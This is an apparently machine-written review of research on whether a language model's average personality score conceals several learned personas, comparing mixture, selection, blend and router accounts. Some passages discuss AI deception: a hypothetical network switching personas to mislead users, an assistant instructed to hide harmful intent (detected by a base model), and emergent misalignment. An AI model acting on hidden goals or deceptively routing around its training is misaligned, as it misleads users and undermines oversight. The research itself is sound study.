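# Can a language model's average personality hide several learned personas, and how would one tell?

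## What "averaged" and "hidden" mean for a language model's personality

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a large collection of books, articles, code and web pages. Researchers give these models the personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people, and they usually report one average score per trait. But the training text comes from millions of writers with different temperaments, and the same average can come from one character or a mix of several. For example, a model that averages 3 out of 5 on extraversion may be producing one moderate character, neither shy nor outgoing. Or it may be producing an outgoing character who answers 5 and a withdrawn one who answers 1, each half the time, which also averages 3.

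### From predicting text to the Assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction takes more than grammar, since continuing a quarrel on a web forum well requires some model of the participants, including their goals, temper and writing style. This is the basic reason to expect several characters in one network.

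A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This process is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probabilities are unchanged at T = 1, and as T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

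Temperature can change a personality score considerably. If a model gives the answer 5 a probability of 55% and the answer 1 a probability of 45%, its average at temperature 1 is 3.2. At temperature 0.5, the answer 5 comes up about 60% of the time and the average is 3.4. At temperature 0, every answer is 5, so the withdrawn character no longer appears in the results, although the model itself hasn't changed. A related setting, top-p, can also remove rare answers, because it restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, an answer with a probability of 8% never appears if another answer has the remaining 92%.

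Testers cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic returns an error if a tester sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and according to its *Release notes* (2026), the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5. Google ignores the setting on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. On these models, a tester can still repeat a question many times but cannot raise the temperature to get unlikely answers more often.

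A base model continues documents, which is not what most users want, so developers post-train it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. In preference training, human or automated raters compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also deliberately shape the model's temperament, a practice that RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* dates to 2024, when Anthropic made character training an explicit stage. The character that speaks by default after post-training is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish it from the network, much as one distinguishes a character in a novel from its author. A commercial chatbot's extraversion score is normally the Assistant's score, and the network may be able to produce many other characters who would score differently.

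### Where the 3 comes from

Most of these questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which presents a statement that may or may not apply and allows only a number in reply, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 meaning "neither agree nor disagree". So a 3 on a statement about sociability can reflect either moderate sociability or an answer that avoids taking a side.

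The procedure Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) used in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* shows how much averaging goes into one score. They gave nine post-trained models 157 items from seven questionnaires, in Chinese and in English, five times each, for a total of 14,130 planned questions. They sent each item as a separate request, with no memory of earlier answers, at the provider's default temperature. They reversed the scores for items that describe the opposite of the trait, such as "I am quiet around strangers" on an extraversion scale, so that a 1 counts as a 5. The trait score is the mean of the valid answers.

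When a model refused an item or gave an unusable reply, Shao and colleagues sent the item again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first usable number. A character that refuses such questions is therefore left out of the score whenever a later attempt gets a more compliant reply. Even with these retries, about a quarter of the items on the main extraversion scale never got a usable answer.

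If the even mix of 1s and 5s arose because each request drew an outgoing or a withdrawn character at random, the answer to a given item would keep flipping between runs. Most of the nine models largely repeated their answers to the same item, though the Chinese model Kimi-K2 was somewhat less consistent. This is evidence against random switching between characters under this prompt. However, the prompt told each model to answer as an AI and to report stable tendencies, which is close to asking for the Assistant by name.

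A mix of 1s and 5s can also average 3 without reflecting any personality. A model that answers 5 to every item scores 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reverse-scored ones, so its average is exactly 3 if the questionnaire has equal numbers of both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, and five of them returned the same number for every item.

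Meyer and colleagues separate the two influences with simple arithmetic. Let F be a respondent's mean raw answer on ordinary items, R the mean raw answer on reversed items, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2, and response bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

A consistent extravert has a high F and a low R, while a yea-sayer scores high on both. On extraversion, F and R moved in opposite directions across 20,993 people (a correlation of −0.75) and together across the 56 models (+0.81). Under the study's measurement model, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, so bias accounts for about an eighth of the differences between people and about nine tenths of the differences between models. The most capable models in the sample showed less bias than the others, but still more than the average human respondent.

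This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a published score as a trait. It does not settle whether a model contains several personas, because Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent and sampled at temperature 0 to remove noise. That was sensible for their question, but it removed variation that someone looking for hidden personas would want to see.

### What counts as one persona

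Nobody can count personas without a rule for telling one from two, and the literature has at least two rules.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. "Latent" means that the text never states these characteristics outright, so a reader has to infer them. Behaviour can vary a lot between situations, but the person's values and the way they respond to each kind of situation must stay fixed. For example, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

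Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use "persona" more narrowly, to mean a behavioural disposition defined by a description and a written rubric. A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the disposition. They studied four dispositions: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They acknowledge that the field has no precise definition of a persona and that their own analysis is limited to traits.

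The two rules can give different counts. Minder and colleagues would count a villain who tells jokes as one persona, while rubric scoring would count two, evil and humorous. Conversely, a cold schemer and a sadist are different people with different motives, but both could score 90 for evil and so count as the same persona under rubric scoring. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil replies by motive and found that the mix of motives shifted during training while the label stayed the same.

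If the model's 5s all come from questions about parties and its 1s all come from questions about work meetings, it could have a single persona under Minder and colleagues' definition, that of a person who is lively among friends and quiet in the office. If the 1s and 5s come in answer to the same question in the same situation, one consistent speaker is a poor explanation and two become plausible. An extraversion rubric would give high and low scores in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. The speaker-based definition is better for studying whether an average hides whole characters. It defines a persona as the set of traits, values and style that stays consistent across what one speaker writes. Rubrics are still useful for measuring a persona's traits one at a time.

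### What the average runs over

"Average personality" can refer to three different operations, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

The simplest kind of average is taken over repeated samples. The tester sends the same prompt many times and averages the answers, which vary only because tokens are drawn at random. The raw answers still exist, so anyone can check whether a mean of 3 came from mostly 3s or from a mix of answers at both ends of the scale.

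An average over contexts pools answers to different prompts. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reviews evidence that describing a persona in the prompt moves Big Five scores in the intended direction, but that scores also move when a question is reworded without changing its meaning or the answer options are reordered. Shao and colleagues also found higher extraversion scores in Chinese than in English on the same questionnaire. Researchers often average such differences away on purpose. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025), for example, takes the mean of 12 items for each trait and then averages its error measure over eight versions of the prompt. This is reasonable if wording only adds noise, but if one wording tends to call up an outgoing character and another a withdrawn one, averaging removes the evidence that there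 are two characters.

The average over writers is harder to examine because it concerns the training text and may happen inside the network. Half the writers might be outgoing and half withdrawn, with nobody in the middle. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal base model as a mixture over unseen speakers. The model in effect samples a speaker who fits the text so far, then samples what that speaker would write. Such a model has learned both groups and keeps them apart, so its average score of 3 appears only when a tester pools the answers.

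Kang and colleagues also warn about short descriptions. If you tell a base model that the speaker is a shy accountant and ask about politics in two separate runs, the two answers may conflict. Kang and colleagues do not regard this as an error, since many different people are shy accountants and each run has picked out a different group of them. A prompt that looks like one context can therefore still average over many writers.

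Post-training works against this variety, since developers want one consistent voice, but it is less clear what that does to the writers. Minder and colleagues call the ordinary Assistant the "nearest available interpolation of voices" in the training text, and elsewhere worry that it may be a patchwork of existing behaviours. In an interpolation, outgoing and withdrawn writers have merged into one character who really does answer 3, and rereading the answers cannot separate them again. In a patchwork, they remain separate, so the Assistant could answer 5 on one topic and 1 on another.

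### Ways of being hidden

Averaging alone can hide a persona, even if nothing about the model conceals it. The withdrawn character answered 1 in half the conversations, but the published table reports only the mean, 3. The individual answers are still on file, and counting how often each one occurred would raise the suspicion that the model has more than one persona.

A persona can also be rare under ordinary prompts. Suppose the model answers 3 in 99% of conversations, and an outgoing character answers 5 in the remaining 1%. The mean is 3.02, which is too close to 3 to stand out. With five repetitions, the number Shao and colleagues used, the chance of seeing that character even once is about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 repetitions. Changing the context usually works better than adding repetitions, because a character that appears in one in a hundred neutral conversations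 may appear in most conversations that begin in the right way.

Post-training can also hide a character by suppressing it, so that a character the base model produced readily becomes unlikely. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence of this for single traits. In versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during its initial training, they located directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to their four traits. Adding such a direction while the finished Assistant was writing still pushed its replies towards the trait. The effect was weaker than before post-training, mostly because of preference training; supervised fine-tuning had weakened it only for impoliteness. Post-training therefore seems to have weakened these traits without erasing them. However, the experiment tested isolated traits such as rudeness or malice, and more would have to survive post-training to preserve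 a whole character with values and a style.

If the Assistant gives a withdrawn answer once in a thousand conversations, withdrawn writers may have been rare in the training text, or post-training may have made such answers less likely. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and many companies do not release the base model needed to find out.

A persona hidden in any of these ways need not be a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. The withdrawn persona in a mixed extraversion score need not do any of this. It is a regularity in the text, and it can go unnoticed without anyone or anything hiding it.

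Even a persona that announces a secret plan is weak evidence that the model is pursuing one. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the phrase with making paperclips, the stock goal of runaway machines in AI stories. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal. More likely, the opening words led the model to write as a character with a secret goal, and it used a familiar one from its training text.

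## Rival accounts of what lies behind the average

A test for hidden personas is useful only if different results would support different explanations. Researchers have proposed at least five. The mixture and superposition accounts mainly describe base models. The selection and blend accounts describe how post-training turns a base model into the Assistant. The router and shoggoth views concern whether personas account for all of the Assistant's behaviour. Because these questions are partly different, a researcher can consistently hold several of the accounts, and some do.

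### Many authors, with context choosing among them

On the mixture account, a model learns many kinds of author and uses the text so far to work out which kind it is continuing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions (type A), a third believe another (type B), and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions between them (type O). Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long and with no author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

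Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O, close to the even split in the training text. A simple classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for type A articles, it wrote type A text 89% of the time. So the network represented the author type and used that representation when writing.

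Averaging could also mislead a tester in this toy case. Across all the articles, A and B beliefs would appear about equally often, as they would in the work of a single type O author. The tester might therefore conclude that one such author wrote the whole encyclopedia, when three types of author did.

Real text is much messier, and Andreas concedes that real models do not infer authors so cleanly. The nearest real example in the paper is an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and forcing its value up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This is good evidence that networks can track something about an author without labels. But an attitude in one review is not a persona, which has to persist across what a speaker writes.

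Kang and colleagues express their mixture over unseen speakers as a formula. If c is the conversation so far, u the next utterance and z the unseen state of the speaker, then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The term p(z | c) is the probability of each possible speaker z given the conversation c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker would write u next. A long sample of one person's dialogue fits far fewer speakers than a short description does, so a model given such a sample should also reproduce that person's other traits, including ones not mentioned in the sample.

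Kang and colleagues reasoned that a good model of human dialogue should predict human text about as well as its own, because both come from roughly the same distribution. Base models came close to this, though matching the spread of human dialogue does not prove that they represent individual speakers. Post-trained models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. Kang and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of context. Even supporters of the mixture account should therefore not expect a finished Assistant to behave like a mixture.

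### A range of characters that never settles

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator, a system that can produce many characters and is not itself any of them. They compare it to an improvising actor who, instead of studying one part beforehand, begins with many possible parts and rules some out with each line. They call the range of characters that still fit the text a "superposition". On this account, the model never settles on one character and has no true voice underneath them.

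This sounds very close to a mixture, and for finished transcripts the two are identical. Suppose half of all writers are outgoing and answer 5 with probability 90% and 1 otherwise, while the other half are withdrawn and do the reverse. If the model draws a speaker first and then answers two questions, both answers are 5 with probability

0.5 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41.

Now suppose the model draws no speaker and only updates the odds. The first answer is 5 half the time. A 5 raises the probability of an outgoing speaker from 50% to 90%, so the second answer is then 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both answers are 5 with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before.

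The difference appears only if the tester regenerates the second answer. If the model had drawn a speaker and kept it, retries after a first answer of 5 would give another 5 about 90% of the time in some conversations and 10% in others, even though the text was the same. If the persona depends only on the text, the rate is 82% in every conversation. Shanahan and colleagues make this argument with the game of twenty questions, in which a model that has supposedly thought of an object can name a different one on a retry. This is consistent with Andreas, who also holds that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. The two papers differ more over what is inside the network. Andreas expects it to contain a representation of the author, whereas Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it represents its characters explicitly.

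Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models placed in a dialogue format, and their account fits post-trained models less well. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models open-ended prompts and found that post-trained models, unlike base models, had largely settled the topic of their reply before writing its first token. When the researchers started the reply themselves on a different topic, the model's later predictions became less certain.

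G. and Lindsey also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Post-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on text they had written themselves than on other text. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read text it had written under eight different personas, entropy was lowest where both writer and reader were the default Assistant. This is hard to explain if the Assistant is just one of many equally available roles. Still, a model can be certain of its topic without having settled on a persona. For example, it could be certain to write about the sea but do so either cheerfully or gloomily.

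### One character, selected and refined

Marks and colleagues call their account the persona selection model. During initial training the network learns to simulate a large repertoire of characters, and post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. If training rewards reply y to prompt x, characters who would be likely to write y become more probable. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule:

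P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

Suppose an outgoing character would write a lively reply 60% of the time and a withdrawn one 20% of the time. If the two start out equally likely, one rewarded example of that reply makes the outgoing character 3 times as likely as the withdrawn one, and ten such examples make it about 59,000 times as likely. The withdrawn character would then almost never answer as the Assistant, although the network could still produce it in a story. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows why selection can hide a persona without removing it.

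Most distinctively, the account predicts that rewarding one behaviour in training will also bring in other behaviours typical of people who act that way. The best-known support is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also leads it to express wishes to harm people. Description alone can also change a model's character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training had included no examples of it doing so. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found trait directions that survive post-training, which also fits the account.

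Much of this evidence was already known when Marks and colleagues published, and fitting an account to known results is easier than predicting new ones. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested a new prediction, that the base model should be able to recognise the Assistant's characters if they come from it. Amram told a post-trained model, OLMo 3 7B, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed any answer that gave the secret away.

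The base model then scored each remaining answer x twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant (A) and once after a neutral description (B). The score was

log P(x | A) − log P(x | B),

summed over 30 answers. Given one set of answers from the secretly harmful assistant and one from an ordinary assistant, this score ranked them correctly 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram simply asked models to identify the source, GPT-4.1 managed 48% and the model that had written the answers 36%.

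This result supports selection less directly than it first appears. The secret came from an instruction, so the experiment does not show that post-training selected anything. The mixture account also implies that a base model should recognise the authors it has learned. The result mainly counts against the idea that a post-trained model's characters are foreign to its base model. The base model also could not tell a secretly harmful assistant from a secretly friendly one when the two wrote number sequences instead of advice.

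### An Assistant blended from many voices

"Selection" suggests that the Assistant existed somewhere in the repertoire before post-training. Minder and colleagues argue instead that post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the Assistant as "an amalgamation of many character archetypes and tropes". Jack Lindsey co-wrote both that paper and the persona selection model, so these are not opposing camps. Still, a character selected whole should have traits that fit together as a real or fictional person's would, while a blend could combine traits that no writer in the training text had together.

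Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant's internal activity with that of hundreds of roles, such as jester, consultant and ghost. The Assistant was near one extreme of the main dimension, which they named the Assistant Axis, but between the extremes on the other leading dimensions, as a blend of personas would be. But they located the Assistant by averaging over 1,200 replies, so a character that was outgoing in half of them and withdrawn in the rest would also have landed in the middle. Showing that the personas have merged would require finding the Assistant in the middle within single replies.

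Marks and colleagues report an exchange that looks more like a patchwork of separate voices. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. The researchers suspect that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says "no" to simple yes-or-no sums and one who is knowledgeable. Few people contradict themselves like this over simple facts. But this is one example, and the researchers attribute it to a poor performance of a single character.

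Minder and colleagues tested whether the characters available in the training text limit what the Assistant can become. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and added short first-person reflections by an invented, principled persona to about a tenth of the documents. In moral dilemmas, Assistants trained on these reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first, while those trained on them only late, or never, favoured learning and creativity. The benefit shrank when the post-training replies did not match the persona. The supply of characters therefore seems to matter, but selection predicts this too, and the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary Assistant is a blend.

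### Behaviour that no persona explains

All the accounts so far assume that a persona is behind the text. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether personas are enough to explain the model's behavior. On the operating system view, at one end of the range, the network is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it runs. The shoggoth view, at the other end, is named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction that online commentators use to depict language models. On this view the network itself has goals, possibly very strange ones, and the Assistant is a mask. They also discuss intermediate cases, such as a second persona that plays the Assistant as an actor would, or a story in which a helpful Assistant is due to turn bad.

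The router view also falls between the extremes. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, and the switching could serve a goal that none of the personas has. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead users without any persona lying.

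A tester could distinguish these possibilities. If Bob is answering, he should also be ignorant of everything else that happened after 2020, whereas a lying Alice would pretend ignorance only of the Olympics.

The best argument for agency outside the personas comes from game-playing systems. Networks that started from random settings learned superhuman chess and Go through trial and error, without human games to copy, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has personas that can pursue goals, and that reusing them is an easier way to fit post-training than building something new. They also note that post-trained models usually behave like base models outside the chat format. Given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming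 notebook file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them outside the chat format, though seeing no sign is only weak evidence against goals that the network might pursue rarely.

### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues found one exception that bears on most of these accounts. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model should perform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and to avoid the other, such as writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it.

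When heads led to the dice problem, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers ran 50 versions of the test, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five avoided ones and swapping the sides of the coin. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The result of the flip is part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect it if the Assistant were only a character who speaks in its own turn.

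Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The 400 items balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so a bias toward the word "heads" could not produce the effect. Base models gave the two tasks nearly equal probability, and among post-trained models the bias toward the harmless task generally grew with model size. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the probability of the harmless task rose from about 55% in the base model to about 70% after preference training on chat replies. It did not rise in a sister model whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning.

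The bias also changed with the Assistant's character. Further training on reckless advice about extreme sports cut the probability of the harmless task in Qwen 2.5 14B from about 81% to 56%, although the training data contained nothing about coin flips or users' preferences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of training lowered the probability below 50%.

The even coin in base models fits the mixture and superposition accounts. The biased coin in finished chatbots is evidence against extending the superposition account to them unchanged, and against the strict form of selection, in which post-training only changes the odds among characters, but it does not rule out looser forms. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters the network simulates. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. A third possibility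 is that the network now predicts stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Nguyen's results do not distinguish leakage from a change in the predictor itself, and Nguyen suggests repeating the test on models trained into distinct characters. The experiment also does not show whether the Assistant is a blend, because a blended character could leak as easily as a selected one.

If a tester asks a finished chatbot to write as a withdrawn person, some of the Assistant's preferences may appear in the answers, and the tester may mistake them for that person's.

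### How complete is the selection account?

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that it is the whole explanation, or that it will remain a good one as post-training grows. Post-training expanded considerably during 2025, and they did not find that persona selection became a worse guide to assistants' behavior, but they call this an intuition and offer no measurement.

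Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence from inside networks may be skewed. Researchers can break a network's activity into thousands of components, called features, and try to label each one. Most features look alike before and after post-training. In one setting they cite, fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. But features that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than features it builds from scratch. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones, and the selection account would look better supported than it is. They call this a streetlight effect, because researchers find what is easiest to see. Such a search could miss a router created by post-training.

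### What each account predicts

The table applies the accounts to a model that averages 3 on extraversion. Few of their supporters have said what they expect from every test, so many entries are inferences from the accounts.

| Account | Repeated sampling | Changing the context | Further training | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Separate groups of 1s and 5s, with consistent answers within each conversation | A long sample from one writer brings out that writer's other traits | The shares of existing personas change | The type of author is readable from the network's activity, and altering it changes the text |
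| Uncommitted superposition | The same transcripts as a mixture, but a retry from midway can change the persona | Each line narrows the range without settling it | The range changes, but the model still settles on no persona | No firm prediction |
| Selection | One steady character, with others rare | Other characters appear when the text moves away from the Assistant's role | Rewarding one trait brings others that usually accompany it | The Assistant reuses representations from the base model |
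| Blend | Mostly 3s if the voices have merged; 1s and 5s divided by topic if they form a patchwork | Merged voices do not separate again within the Assistant; a patchwork changes with the topic | A coherent persona in the early training text makes the Assistant more coherent | The Assistant lies between other characters even within single replies |
| Router or shoggoth | Possibly one steady character until a particular cue appears | Switches follow what post-training rewarded, even when no persona has a reason to switch | More trial-and-error training adds behaviour that fits no character | Mechanisms absent from the base model affect which persona appears or what it does |

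## How an average score can conceal several personas

A model that switches between two personas can have the same average score on every question as a model with one persona and no strong leanings. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know which answers came from the same conversation, and averaging removes that information.

### First a speaker, then the text

The mixture formula from Kang and colleagues describes drawing a speaker z who fits the conversation c, then an utterance u from that speaker:

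p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

With only two possible personas, A and B, the integral becomes a sum:

p(agree | c) = p(agree | A) × P(A | c) + p(agree | B) × P(B | c).

Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements about enjoying company, and the model can only agree or disagree. Persona A is outgoing and agrees with each statement with probability 0.9. Persona B is withdrawn and agrees with probability 0.1. If the two are equally likely at the start, the model agrees with the first statement with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A single persona that answers at random would also agree half the time.

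Kang and colleagues give a reason to expect base models to come close to the formula. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the text that came next). This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. So if many speakers wrote the text, the best possible predictor is a mixture over those speakers. The argument assumes representative data and training that runs to completion. It also concerns only the model's output, not how the network arrives at its probabilities.

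### Why prediction rewards guessing the writer

A source of text is non-ergodic if one long sample from it does not show what the whole source is like. The web is non-ergodic because ten years of one person's diary reveal little about how other people write. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model trained on such a source can predict well only by using the text so far to infer which part of the source that text comes from.

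On the ten statements, a predictor that ignores earlier answers always gives "agree" a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 1 bit per answer (the uncertainty in one fair coin toss), or 10 bits for the questionnaire. Training favors lower loss, which a predictor can achieve by applying Bayes' rule to the earlier answers. Persona A is nine times as likely as B to agree, so each "agree" multiplies the odds of A by 9, and each "disagree" divides them by 9. After one "agree", the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability of a second is 0.82, as in the earlier example with two questions. After two, the odds are 81 to 1 and the probability of a third is 0.89. This predictor's average loss falls from 1 bit for the first answer to 0.68 for the second, then approaches 0.47, for a total of about 5.7 bits.

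Riechers and colleagues tested the theory on a very similar problem. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of coin flips, each from a single coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. During training, the networks' prediction error at each position approached the theoretical value. When the researchers gave the networks flips from a fair coin, the error rose at first, because any first flip is evidence for a biased coin. Similarly, one lively opening sentence from a moderate writer could make a model overestimate the chance that the writer is an extravert.

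Some sources are much easier to tell apart than others. A text that mentions Mr. Dursley is almost certainly about Harry Potter and not Willy Wonka, so one name is enough to identify the source. Two coins that land heads at different rates can only be told apart gradually, over repeated flips, because both produce heads and tails. Personas are mostly like the coins, since outgoing and withdrawn people use largely the same words.

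There is also evidence that networks store the result of this inference. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from sources with a few hidden states. An ideal observer would hold a "belief state", a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. The researchers could read these probabilities from the networks' internal activity with linear regression.

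In one of their tasks, many different belief states gave the same prediction for the next symbol and differed only in their predictions about later ones. The networks still represented these states differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the corresponding internal states, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%. This matters for personas because two people can give the same answer to the next question and still disagree ten questions later.

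These were toy networks trained on toy languages, but the result has since held in larger models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden processes. Linear regression recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² (share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the stored belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions substantially worse, so the models were using the stored belief to predict.

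Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. One model wrote normal prose while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens. A small network trained only on the prose picked up the hidden variable. A linear readout from its activity identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. None of these hidden variables was a persona. One helpful difference is that a persona should stay the same for the whole document.

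### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested updating over actual personas. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, whether various statements were things it would say. Before the question, they placed up to 128 similar questions in the prompt, with the answers a certain persona would give, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model's own answer fitted the persona, and modelled it as

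log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio).

The prior odds compare the persona with all alternatives before the model has seen any examples. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the persona explains the examples than the alternatives do. Adding up evidence this way gives an S-shaped curve, in which the model's answers barely change at first, then switch quickly and level off. On held-out data, the correlation between the predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

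The match with Bayes' rule was only approximate. For an ideal observer, ten independent examples carry ten times the evidence of one, but Bigelow and colleagues had to let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already found a more basic departure. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's prediction should stay the same on average. In the ten-item example, it moves from 0.5 to either 0.82 or 0.18, equally often, so its average stays at 0.5. Language models violated this condition, and Falck and colleagues reject the claim that they learn from context in a strictly Bayesian way. The mixture formula is therefore best treated as an approximation, and the exact figures in the ten-item example as what an ideal mixture would produce.

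Two other experiments roughly fit this picture. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tracked a post-trained model's internal state as it read first-person statements by a persona. The study scored how far the state moved towards the average state for that persona, and the final score averaged 0.96 across three personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to text written in character. The model assigned the opening tokens a much lower probability without a prompt describing the role than with one, but most of the gap closed over several dozen tokens. The paper offers a Bayesian explanation only as speculation, in which the model initially assigns a high probability to the Assistant persona and gradually lowers it.

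That starting expectation strongly affects what a personality test measures. Suppose a persona has prior odds of one to a million in a post-trained model, and every answer typical of it multiplies the odds by 9. The persona would become more likely than the Assistant only after seven such answers, or more if the model discounts evidence in the way Bigelow and colleagues found. A test that asks one question per conversation would therefore measure little besides the prior.

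### Ten answers from one conversation

Now suppose a tester puts all ten statements in each of many conversations. Every statement still averages 0.5, whether the model has two personas or the single indifferent one. But if A and B are both present, the model agrees with nearly everything in some conversations and almost nothing in others.

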